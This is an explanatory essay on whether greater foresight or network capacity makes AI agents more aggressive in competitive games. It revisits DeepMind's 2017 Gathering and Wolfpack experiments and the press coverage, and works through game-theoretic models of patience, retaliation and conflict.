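# Does Greater Foresight Make AI Agents More Aggressive in Competitive Games?

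## What is being claimed, and what counts as foresight and aggression?

Multi-agent AI research examines what happens when several AI systems act in one environment, where one system's gain may be another's loss. In some environments the systems can harm each other, for example by knocking a rival out of a game or using up a shared resource before others reach it. A recurring claim about such experiments is that more capable systems attack more, or sooner, because they look further ahead. The claim goes back to a 2017 study at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which pairs of agents competed for virtual apples, and it has since been made about agents built on language models.

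The claim combines three statements: a more capable agent sees further ahead, seeing further makes attacking look more advantageous, and the agent therefore attacks more often or earlier. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. A stronger agent may be stronger because it aims better, and have no more foresight than a weak one. An agent that sees further ahead may foresee retaliation and decide not to attack. An agent that does benefit from attacking may attack only once, late in the game, when its rival can no longer retaliate.

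Press reports of the 2017 study confused how soon agents attacked with how often they attacked. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* described more intelligent networks as "quicker" to get aggressive and, a few lines later, as attacking more frequently. ScienceAlert wrote that larger networks were more willing to sabotage an opponent "early". DeepMind's own announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), attributed the extra attacks to a "capacity to implement more complex strategies" and reported how often agents attacked, not how soon.

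### An apple-gathering game

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the apple game, called Gathering, in which two players collect apples on a grid. An agent is the program that controls one player. At each time step, it receives a view of part of the grid and picks one of eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and training adjusts the agent to raise its total reward. The apple grows back after a set delay. Two hits from the beam remove a player for a set number of steps. A hit earns no reward, so the only benefit of firing is time alone with the apples.

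A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, such as "walk to the nearest apple, and fire whenever the rival lines up." A single shot is one action chosen by that rule. A Markov game consists of a set of states (here, the positions of players and apples), the actions open to each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the players' actions, not on earlier states. One episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps.

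### The discount factor

An agent that learns in such a game needs some way to compare an apple now with an apple later. The standard way is to add up all future rewards and shrink each one according to its delay:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. An apple ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an apple now if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99.

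The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead an agent looks, about 10 when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning programs often use the same conversion to set their search horizon. The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. When γ is 0.99, the default in Gathering, an apple 100 steps away still counts for more than a third as much as an apple now.

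Patience could therefore make attacking worthwhile. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to chase and hit a rival, and gains two extra apples ten steps later. At γ = 0.9 the attack is worth 2 × 0.35 − 1, or about −0.30 apples, so the agent does better to leave the rival alone. At γ = 0.99 the same attack is worth about +0.81 apples.

If the rival also returns and retaliates, the attacker loses two apples at step 50. At γ = 0.9 that loss is too distant to matter, and attacking is still not worthwhile. At γ = 0.96 attacking is just worthwhile, with a total value of about +0.07. At γ = 0.99 the retaliation weighs heavily enough to bring the total down to about −0.40. So the impatient agent and the very patient one both refrain, while the one in between attacks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example of this reversal, in which one branch of a fork yields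 rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's value is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at γ = 0.5, and the best policy takes it only for intermediate values of γ. Giving the future more weight can therefore make attacking more or less attractive, depending on what the consequences are and when they occur.

### Three kinds of foresight

Foresight can mean the weight an agent puts on the future, but it can also mean planning depth, the number of future moves an agent simulates before it chooses. Studies define planning depth differently. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes it as "how much further from my current state am I thinking of" and counts the gems, from one to eight, that a person plans to collect on a grid, while studies of board games count single moves by alternating players. A depth of five can therefore mean different things in different experiments.

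An agent can have a high γ and no planning depth, as the Gathering agents did. Each was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the discounted reward that will follow each action. It does not simulate future states when it acts. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". Their experiment therefore cannot show that deeper planning makes agents aggressive, whatever it shows about patience.

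Foresight can also refer to accuracy, meaning whether the future the agent predicts actually occurs. Jiang and colleagues showed that a longer horizon can lead to worse decisions when the agent's model is inaccurate. They generated 1,000 small random decision problems, had a planner estimate each problem's workings from limited data, and scored the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. With little data, planning at a lower γ, and so over a shorter horizon, could give better results than planning at 0.99. The best planning γ tended to rise as the data grew. They attributed this to overfitting, because a longer horizon lets more policies qualify as possibly optimal, and a planner with a poor model is then more likely to select one that fits the model's errors. Those problems had a single agent. A rival whose behaviour changes as it learns is presumably harder to predict, so planning far ahead may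 be even less reliable against one.

People also mistake capacity and capability for foresight. Capacity is the size of an agent's neural network. A larger network can learn more complicated behaviour, such as aiming at a moving target, without any change in γ or added planning. Capability is how well a model performs across tasks, as measured by benchmarks or ratings. The popular claim assumes that more capable models have more foresight, but the evidence for this in language models is mixed.

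*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models, then reconstructed the moves that 14 of them had considered in their written reasoning. Models that searched more won more, but the gain came from breadth, the number of candidate moves considered at the first step. Once the analysis controlled for breadth, search depth did not predict how well a model played. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, compared with an estimated four to six for human players. They also made little use of the lookahead they wrote down, since the choice model that best fitted their moves left out everything beyond the immediate position. This is a clear case of better play without deeper foresight, though it covers only one board game and the analysis had to leave out proprietary models because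 they do not reveal their full reasoning.

How far ahead a language model can plan also depends on whether it can write out its steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on path-finding puzzles of varying length without letting them reason in writing. A tiny network trained from scratch solved puzzles of up to three steps, the far larger GPT-4o reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven. Models trained to write out the intermediate steps solved puzzles of twenty steps, the most tested, so writing increased planning depth much more than model size did.

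A language model also has no γ that an experimenter can look up, so researchers have to infer one from its choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of money. Using a standard questionnaire of this kind, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports discount rates of 0.0016 to 0.0025 for models without an assigned persona, against 0.013 for people, which would make the models far more patient. *Utility Engineering* (2025) set aside models whose answers were inconsistent and found that larger models' choices fit a hyperbolic curve, as human choices usually do, better than the exponential curve that a constant γ produces. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not trade delay against money consistently. If that last result is typical, a single number may not describe a model's patience. Choices about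 money are also a weak guide to when the same model would attack a rival in a game.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

Whether attack is a failure of cooperation, and what drives it, depends on the payoffs. Game theorists describe a two-player choice between cooperating and defecting with four numbers. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma when all of these hold:

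- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the one exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" and "fear" strictly for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, not for psychological states. The three classic dilemmas differ only in which of these differences is positive, as Leibo and colleagues' example payoffs show. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the terms to players with unequal payoffs by requiring the relevant difference to be positive for each player.

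| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only stable outcome. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator but cooperating with a defector, so in the stable outcomes one player defects and the other cooperates. The Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the only reason to defect is the worry that the other player will. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) sets out these equilibria side by side.

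When foresight means accurate prediction, its effect depends on the game. If an agent correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate in a single round, that prediction gives it a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and a reason to defect in Chicken, but does not change its best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a game of many steps, cooperation and defection refer to whole policies. Leibo and colleagues sorted trained Gathering agents into more and less aggressive groups, matched them against each other, and averaged the rewards to estimate the payoffs R, P, S and T. When these payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their formal definition makes each payoff a discounted sum, so changing γ can alter the payoffs enough to turn one kind of dilemma into another or remove the dilemma.

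### What counts as aggression

Attacking and defecting are the same act in Gathering, where the defector is the player who fires, but they can be separate in other games. In Wolfpack, the hunting game from the same study, a wolf defects by catching the prey alone, without attacking the other wolf. A player can also attack without defecting. The games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* give players a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. When a player uses it on someone who takes more than a fair share, the attack enforces cooperation.

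Over-harvesting is different from attacking other players, and one can fall as the other rises. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of agents to harvest apples that regrow only while other apples remain nearby. Agents could also fire a beam that removes a player for 25 steps. At first they learned not to use the beam and to harvest ever faster. The stock then collapsed partway through each episode, and at the low point agents collected less than half of what they had gathered when acting at random. Later in training they learned to fire at one another, and the apples recovered because removed players could not harvest. Judged by the number of attacks, the agents had become worse, even though the stock was healthier. Overuse can also cause harm without any attacks. In *Increasing intelligence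 in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the harm comes from too many agents trying to use a limited resource at once, and whether more sophisticated agents make it worse depends on the resource's capacity relative to the number of agents.

Researchers measure attacks in different ways. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues divided the number of beam shots, including misses, by the time when both players were in the game. Perolat and colleagues used a peace score, the average number of players not in time-out, which depends on hits. An agent whose aim improves could fire less and still remove its rivals for longer, so it would seem less aggressive by shot rate but more aggressive by peace score. Neither measure fully captures severity. For example, a count of shots gives the same weight to a shot that removes a player for five steps and one that removes it for the rest of the game.

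Neither measure records timing. An agent that fires fifty times, all after step 600, attacks often but late. A higher rate of fire can come with an earlier first shot, a later one, or no change, so researchers have to log the step of the first attack to tell whether an agent attacks sooner. "Sooner" can also mean either earlier in a game or earlier in training. A larger network that learned to aim after fewer practice games would become aggressive earlier in training, but might never fire earlier within a game.

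## Where did the claim come from, and what did the original experiments find?

Leibo and colleagues wanted to build a better model of social dilemmas, not to test whether intelligence makes agents aggressive. Standard models treat cooperation as a single choice, but in real disputes people also have to learn how to cooperate or defect, they see only part of what is going on, and they can cooperate to varying degrees. Leibo and colleagues built two games with these features, Gathering and Wolfpack, and ran three experiments. The first varied the rules of Gathering, the second varied the rules of Wolfpack, and the third, which is the source of the popular claim, varied the agents.

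### How the agents learned

Each agent saw a small colour image of the grid, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units turned the image into eight estimates of discounted reward, one for each action. Q(s, a) stands for the estimate for action a when the agent sees view s. Except when exploring at random, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new view s′, training moves the estimate a little towards what happened:

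Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α sets the size of the adjustment, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the best action's value in the new view. A shot always earns r = 0, so firing can gain value only through the γ term. If removing the rival brings one extra apple 20 steps later, that apple adds about 0.82 to the value of the shot when γ is 0.99, the default, and about 0.12 when γ is 0.9.

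The agents began by acting at random, so about one action in eight was a shot. The share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. Training lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes. Both agents learned at the same time, and each treated the other as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues write that "agents do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning".

The agents also had no short-term memory and so could not infer what a rival intended, Leibo said in a Bloomberg report that TechCentral ran as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*. An agent that returned after being removed had no record of who had shot it, so it might still shoot a rival that was in line, but not in retaliation. This matters for any conclusion about foresight, because fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons for a far-sighted player to hold back.

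### Scarce apples and long removals

In the first experiment, Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different combinations of two settings: how many steps an apple took to grow back and how many steps a removed player stayed out. They measured how often the agents fired. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences emerged early in training and mostly persisted. When the rate of fire changed with further training, it almost always rose. This is the paper's only finding about timing, and it concerns timing in training, not within a game.

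When apples are scarce, a rival does more harm to an agent, because every apple the rival takes is one the agent might have had. A longer removal time increases both what an agent gains by hitting its rival and what it loses when it is hit. The rate of fire alone is not enough to tell which of these two effects matters more to the agents.

The payoff matrices help separate these motives. Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They then estimated the four payoffs for each combination of settings.

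Some settings produced no dilemma. Most of the rest produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear gave players a reason to fire. Greed is a reason because a player who removes a peaceful rival has all the apples for a while. Fear is a reason because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some.

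These figures describe the finished policies but leave out how hard those policies were for the agents to learn. Leibo and colleagues thought matrix models miss this difficulty, and they used the game Wolfpack to show it.

### Hunting together or alone

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. Leibo and colleagues explained the larger reward by saying that scavengers might steal the carcass from one wolf but would have more trouble with two. They measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so the score is 1 if the wolves always capture alone and 0 if they always capture together.

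The wolves hunted together more when the bonus or the capture radius was larger. Part of the radius effect may be mechanical, since with a larger radius a wolf can be farther away and still count as taking part. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met first and then hunted side by side, or one found the prey and waited for the other to arrive. The payoff matrices from Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

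Some versions of Wolfpack and most of the dilemmas in Gathering had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so they would be the same situation in a matrix model. Leibo and colleagues used their third experiment to argue that the two games were different.

### Changing the agents

The third experiment drew on social psychology research into whether traits such as consideration of future consequences affect how much people cooperate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that their simple agents had no direct equivalent of such traits, so they varied three things instead: the size of the network, the size of the store of past experience it learned from, and γ.

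| Change | Shots in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More | More | Gathering: the benefit of a hit comes later. Wolfpack: none |
| Larger experience store | Fewer | Fewer | Gathering: practice helps dodging more than aiming. Wolfpack: more chance to learn joint hunting |
| Larger network | More | Fewer | The behaviour that is harder to learn needs a larger network |

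Only the comparison of discount factors (γ) directly tests patience. In both games, agents with a higher γ defected more readily. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggested that this was because hitting a rival brings a benefit only later, when the attacker collects apples undisturbed. When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high γ did not learn to attack, which supports this explanation. Apples then grew back faster than a single agent could collect them, so removing the rival gained nothing.

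That explanation does not apply to Wolfpack. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a reward now for a larger one later, so patience would seem to favour waiting. But the more patient wolves hunted alone more often, and Leibo and colleagues did not say why. This result is evidence that patience increased defection in a second game, but not that it increased aggression, because a lone capture is not an attack.

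We also can't infer from the Gathering result what patient agents would do if they could remember and punish an attack. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a repeated dilemma in which the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation only if γ is high enough, with a threshold of 1/2 in its worked example. Patience favours cooperation in this dilemma, the reverse of what happened in Gathering. Two experimenters testing the same learning method on that example could therefore report opposite findings if one set γ to 0.4 and the other to 0.6.

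The agents learned from a store of recent steps, with new steps replacing the oldest. Leibo and colleagues compared their default store of 100,000 steps (roughly 100 episodes) with one of a million (roughly 1,000 episodes). The larger store reduced defection in both games. The researchers reasoned that it gave each agent more experience of the other's behaviour. In Gathering, this would help an agent dodge more than it would help it aim, and in Wolfpack it would help the wolves learn to hunt together.

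If they were right, this is the closest the study came to testing foresight as accurate prediction, and agents that knew their rivals better attacked less, the opposite of the popular claim. But a larger store also holds older data. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when several agents learn at once, old experience reflects how the others used to behave and can confuse an agent about how they behave now. They named Leibo and colleagues among researchers who had kept only a small store of recent experience to avoid this.

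Outdated experience could explain why agents fired less in Gathering, since an agent that trains on a rival's old movements may learn to aim badly. This is less convincing for Wolfpack, where outdated information about a partner should make joint hunting harder, but joint hunting increased. Leibo and colleagues' explanation fits both games better, but they did not check whether agents with the larger store of experience had become better at dodging.

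Agents with the larger network fired more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explained both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. A small network may learn to collect apples but not to attack. In Wolfpack, cooperation needs the larger network, because wolves hunting together must each adjust to where the other is, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

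On this explanation, extra capacity makes an agent better at whatever is difficult and worthwhile, and whether that is aggression depends on the game. The reversal between the two games is good evidence against larger networks simply being more aggressive. It is also evidence against treating network size as a kind of patience. If a larger network acted like a higher γ, agents with larger networks would have hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, but they did so less often.

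The explanation is still untested. Leibo and colleagues judged which behaviour was harder by reasoning about the games. They did not test whether the small network would fire as often as the large one if aiming were easier. They also did not report hits, where better aim should have been most visible.

The experiments used only two network sizes, so we also can't tell whether aggression keeps rising as networks grow, levels off once a network can aim, or even falls. Leibo and colleagues noted that the most efficient peaceful play in Gathering takes some coordination too, because two agents heading for the same apple waste effort. An agent with a network large enough to learn that coordination could gain less from firing, though nobody has shown this.

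### Later versions of the games

No published study appears to have repeated the comparisons of γ, experience store and network size. Researchers have often used Gathering and Wolfpack, but mostly to test methods for producing cooperation, and usually with changes to the rules or learning method.

The payoff result has some independent support. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) used a version of Gathering in which apples returned after 40 steps and two hits removed a player for 20 steps. Their learning method and their way of producing cooperators and defectors both differed from those of Leibo and colleagues. They trained defectors on their own rewards alone, while cooperators also received credit for half of the other player's. They then mixed the two policies in different proportions to get players ranging from aggressive to peaceful.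 Each player gained by becoming less cooperative, but both did better when both cooperated, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Wang and colleagues then gave agents a way to respond to each other. A second network estimated how cooperative the other player was over the last 50 steps, mainly by how often it fired, and the agent answered with a slightly more cooperative policy. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started out as defectors, though this took longer in Gathering than in the other game they tested, in which two players with different tastes share apples and pears. The result shows that agents can avoid aggression in Gathering once they can observe and answer each other's behaviour, which the 2017 agents could not do. It does not show that selfish agents would discover reciprocity, because Wang and colleagues built it into their agents.

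*Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Ji, Qin and Lei, 2023), a student project at ETH Zürich, rebuilt both games to test a planner that gives agents extra rewards for cooperating. The planner did not increase cooperation in either game. In this version of Gathering, there were at most three apples, which reappeared in random places, and a single hit removed a player. The students also gave the agents a form of memory, because networks without it failed to learn an effective policy. Because of these differences, the results neither confirm nor contradict the 2017 findings.

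The name "Gathering" can be misleading because it doesn't always refer to the same game. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses it for a game like that of Perolat and colleagues, in which overharvesting can destroy the supply of apples, which cannot happen in the original. The researchers also had to correct a flaw in the version they used, which let both players remove each other in the same step. Some players learned to do this repeatedly, so neither collected anything. Someone who counted only attacks might have mistaken this for a finding about aggression.

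Researchers were still using Gathering in 2026, with language models writing the agents' policies as computer programs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a large map with about 120 places where apples grow, and keeps the rule that two hits remove a player, in this case for 25 steps. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the best program for Gathering came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It shares out the apples efficiently by giving each agent its own territory and looking ahead to find the apple each agent can collect soonest, including apples that have yet to grow back. But a single program controls all the agents, and the researchers wanted cooperation, so the result is weak evidence of what competing agents would do with the same ability.

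### How the press reported it

The popular version of the study came from the announcement on DeepMind's website. In it, Leibo and colleagues described the effects of scarcity and network size, and illustrated the second with graphs comparing a small network and a large one. They did not mention γ or the experience store. Bloomberg, Fortune and Gizmodo all drew on the announcement, and none of their reports mentioned γ either, so their readers did not learn about the result that concerned patience. The later claim that agents attack because they look further ahead applies an explanation that fits the γ result to a finding about network size.

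Reporters also treated network size as intelligence. The Bloomberg report on TechCentral described "more intelligent agents that drew on larger neural networks", and Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* referred to increased "computational power". ScienceAlert wrote that aggression appeared only when the team tested "more and more complex forms of DeepMind". DeepMind tested two network sizes, and its graph shows that aggression rose with scarcity and was higher throughout for the larger network.

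The idea that the agents attacked early seems to have developed as one outlet borrowed from another. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful*, which credited DeepMind's announcement via Bloomberg, said the larger network was "quicker to start sabotaging the other player". Gizmodo may have meant that the larger network learned faster, since it also called that network quicker to understand Wolfpack, but the paper did not compare learning speeds by network size. ScienceAlert cited Gizmodo for its claim about "early" sabotage, and OODA Loop then reprinted the passage. Nobody in this chain had data on when the first attack came.

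Descriptions of scarcity added to the confusion. In the experiment, scarcity was a setting that stayed the same throughout an episode, and the more aggressive agents had trained in games where apples always grew back slowly. Engadget instead described two agents that collected apples peacefully at first and opened fire as the pile dwindled, and ScienceAlert gave a similar account. The announcement's wording made this mistake easy by describing agents learning to tag each other "as the number of apples is reduced".

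ScienceAlert also wrote that the system becomes aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose", but Gathering has no winner or loser. An agent's reward depends only on the apples it collects, and it never sees its rival's total. Quartz overstated the amount of training by reporting 40 million "rounds" of the game instead of the paper's 40 million steps. IFLScience later traced the much-repeated phrase "highly aggressive" to the finding about scarcity, and explained that the study was about how cooperation develops.

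Several of the early reports were more careful. Bloomberg and Engadget explained that aiming is harder than collecting apples, and that the larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack. Morris (2017), in Fortune's *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, accurately quoted the finding about frequency and described the reversal in Wolfpack. But Morris also concluded that smart robots would have no inherent hesitation about harming each other, or presumably people. That conclusion is too broad to draw from agents that could not remember the previous step.

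In *Artificial intelligence*, an essay published by O'Reilly, Loukides (2017) thought that we could learn nothing from the experiment, because the designers had supplied the weapon: "If you don't want AI agents to shoot, don't give them guns." Firing was indeed the only way one player could affect another, apart from taking apples or getting in the way, so it is no surprise that agents seeking an advantage learned to fire. But the agents had the same beam in every version of Gathering and used it much less when apples were plentiful, so the scarcity of apples did much to determine how often they fired.

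## When does it pay a far-sighted player to attack first?

A player who attacks in Gathering gives up reward now for reward later, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how patient the player must be for the attack to be worthwhile.

### Attack as an investment

Suppose two players share a patch that yields one apple per step, so each collects 0.5 per step on average. One can spend five steps chasing and hitting the other, collecting nothing in that time. The rival then disappears for 25 steps, and the attacker collects the rival's 0.5 apples per step as well as its own. When the rival returns, they share the patch as before.

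The attacker loses 0.5 apples in each of the first 5 steps and gains an extra 0.5 in each of the next 25. With a discount factor of γ, these come to:

Loss = 0.5 × (1 − γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

Gain = 0.5 × (γ⁵ − γ³⁰) / (1 − γ)

The attack is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss, which simplifies to 2γ⁵ − γ³⁰ > 1. That holds when γ is above about 0.87. At γ = 0.8, the attacker ends up 0.9 apples worse off; at 0.9, it is 0.7 apples better off; and at 0.99, it is 8.1 apples better off.

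The threshold moves when the rules change:

| Steps the attack takes | Steps the rival is away | Extra apples per step | Attack pays when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 5 | For good | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.1 | Never |

Removing the rival permanently hardly lowers the threshold, because an agent with γ = 0.87 gives almost no weight to rewards more than 30 steps away. The length of the removal matters a great deal to a more patient agent. At γ = 0.99, the attack brings in 2.1 apples if the rival is gone for 10 steps and 45 if it never returns.

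The last two rows of the table cover cases where apples are plentiful, so a rival's absence adds little. If it adds only 0.1 apples per step, attacking is never worthwhile, however patient the player is. This matches how Leibo and colleagues' patient agents behaved when apples were very abundant.

The threshold is also higher when attacks can miss. If half of them miss, and each miss wastes the same five steps, the threshold rises from 0.87 to 0.93. An agent with a γ of 0.9 would then leave its rival alone, but it would start attacking if it learned to hit every time, even with the same γ.

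### The threat of retaliation

So far, the rival has returned after an attack and behaved as before. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how the other player responds. As before, the temptation payoff T is 4, the reward R for mutual cooperation is 3, and the punishment P for mutual defection is 1. Suppose both players follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever.

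A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when:

γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

At γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 13. Patience has the opposite effect here from in the apple example, because the gain from defecting comes first and the loss comes later.

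The threshold also depends on how long the punishment lasts. If the players return to cooperation after one round of punishment, a defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection only if γ is at least 1/2.

The folk theorem generalises this result. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a simple version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, part of their game theory course. If every player prefers some other outcome to a stable outcome of the single-round game, and all the players are patient enough, they can sustain the better outcome in every round by threatening to go back to the worse one for good. The threat is credible because the worse outcome is stable, so nobody gains by failing to carry it out.

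In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove a version that covers many more outcomes. With two players, it applies to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

That generality is also why the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. Under the theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes (Rasmusen, 1992), and mutual defection in every round is one of them, however patient the players are. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.9 makes cooperation possible in the example above, but two players who start out defecting have no reason to stop.

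The theorem also relies on conditions that a game may not meet. In its basic form, each player has to see what the other did, and the victim has to be able to punish. The game must have no known last round, since defection in that round can lead players to defect in all the earlier ones. The theorem doesn't explain how players would adopt a rule like grim trigger. The 2017 agents could not have used grim trigger at any γ, because they had no memory of being shot.

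People respond to the threat of retaliation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), volunteers played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. For a player who wants the highest expected total, the probability of continuing has the same effect as γ. A higher probability made people significantly less opportunistic, by close to the amount theory predicts.

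### Apples with retaliation

Suppose the rival in the apple example retaliates when it returns after its 25 steps, and the two players then fight for the rest of the game. Each collects 0.3 apples per step instead of 0.5, so the attacker loses 0.2 apples per step from step 30 onwards.

Attacking is now worthwhile only when γ is between about 0.87 and 0.98, so once again only agents of intermediate patience attack. An agent with a γ of 0.99 now loses 6.7 apples by attacking, whereas before it gained 8.1.

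A brief retaliation is a much weaker deterrent. If the rival returns, takes five steps to hit the attacker, removes it for 25 steps and then goes back to collecting peacefully, the attack still gains the attacker 0.3 apples at γ = 0.99. The attack results in a net loss only when γ is above about 0.991.

A longer removal also weakens the deterrent, because it delays retaliation. At γ = 0.99, attacking is worthwhile even against a rival that will fight forever, as long as the first hit removes the rival for at least 39 steps. Game designers often choose the removal time for convenience, but in this example it determines whether a patient agent attacks.

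The agent must also predict the retaliation. An agent that has met only forgiving rivals would expect to gain 8.1 apples by attacking, but would lose 6.7 against a rival that retaliates. Making this agent more patient without improving its predictions would make it more confident in its mistaken decision to attack.

### When the loser cannot hit back

If the first hit removes a rival permanently, no retaliation follows. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which shaped much later work on the causes of war, illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Fearon points out that repeated play cannot make such a promise credible, however much the two care about the future, because a dead player cannot punish the shooter by refusing to cooperate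 in the next round.

Economists have built several models in which winning brings a lasting advantage. In one of them, from *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), players waste more when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources could grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. Because the players cannot settle, the model explains why patient rivals might spend more on fighting, but not why they would choose to fight.

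Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, find that players may go to war even when they can settle. In the short run, both would do better by sharing what is available. But if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound, and a player who settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

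McBride and Skaperdas (2014) turned this idea into a laboratory game in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. Two players compete for a prize of 100 points per round, and each pays 30 points for arms. If both choose to settle, they split the prize and each nets 20 points per round for as long as the game lasts. If either chooses conflict, a coin flip picks the winner and the fight destroys 30 points of the first prize. From then on, the winner takes all 100 points per round and no longer pays for arms, while the loser gets nothing.

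A fight causes a single loss of 30 points, while under armed peace the two players lose 60 points in every later round. Fighting therefore has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the game continues is above 30/(60 + 30), or 1/3. The Prisoner's Dilemma example coincidentally has the same threshold, but there cooperation holds only when the probability is above it.

Conflict can benefit a player in this game only because it saves spending on arms to guard the peace. Without that saving, fighting would never be worthwhile, however long the game was likely to last, because each player is as likely to lose the prize as to win it. The attacker in the apple example benefits even without the saving, since it always wins and takes its rival's share.

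McBride and Skaperdas tested 72 students, using the same three continuation probabilities as Dal Bó:

| Probability of another round | Expected points if both settle | Expected points from conflict | Choices of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
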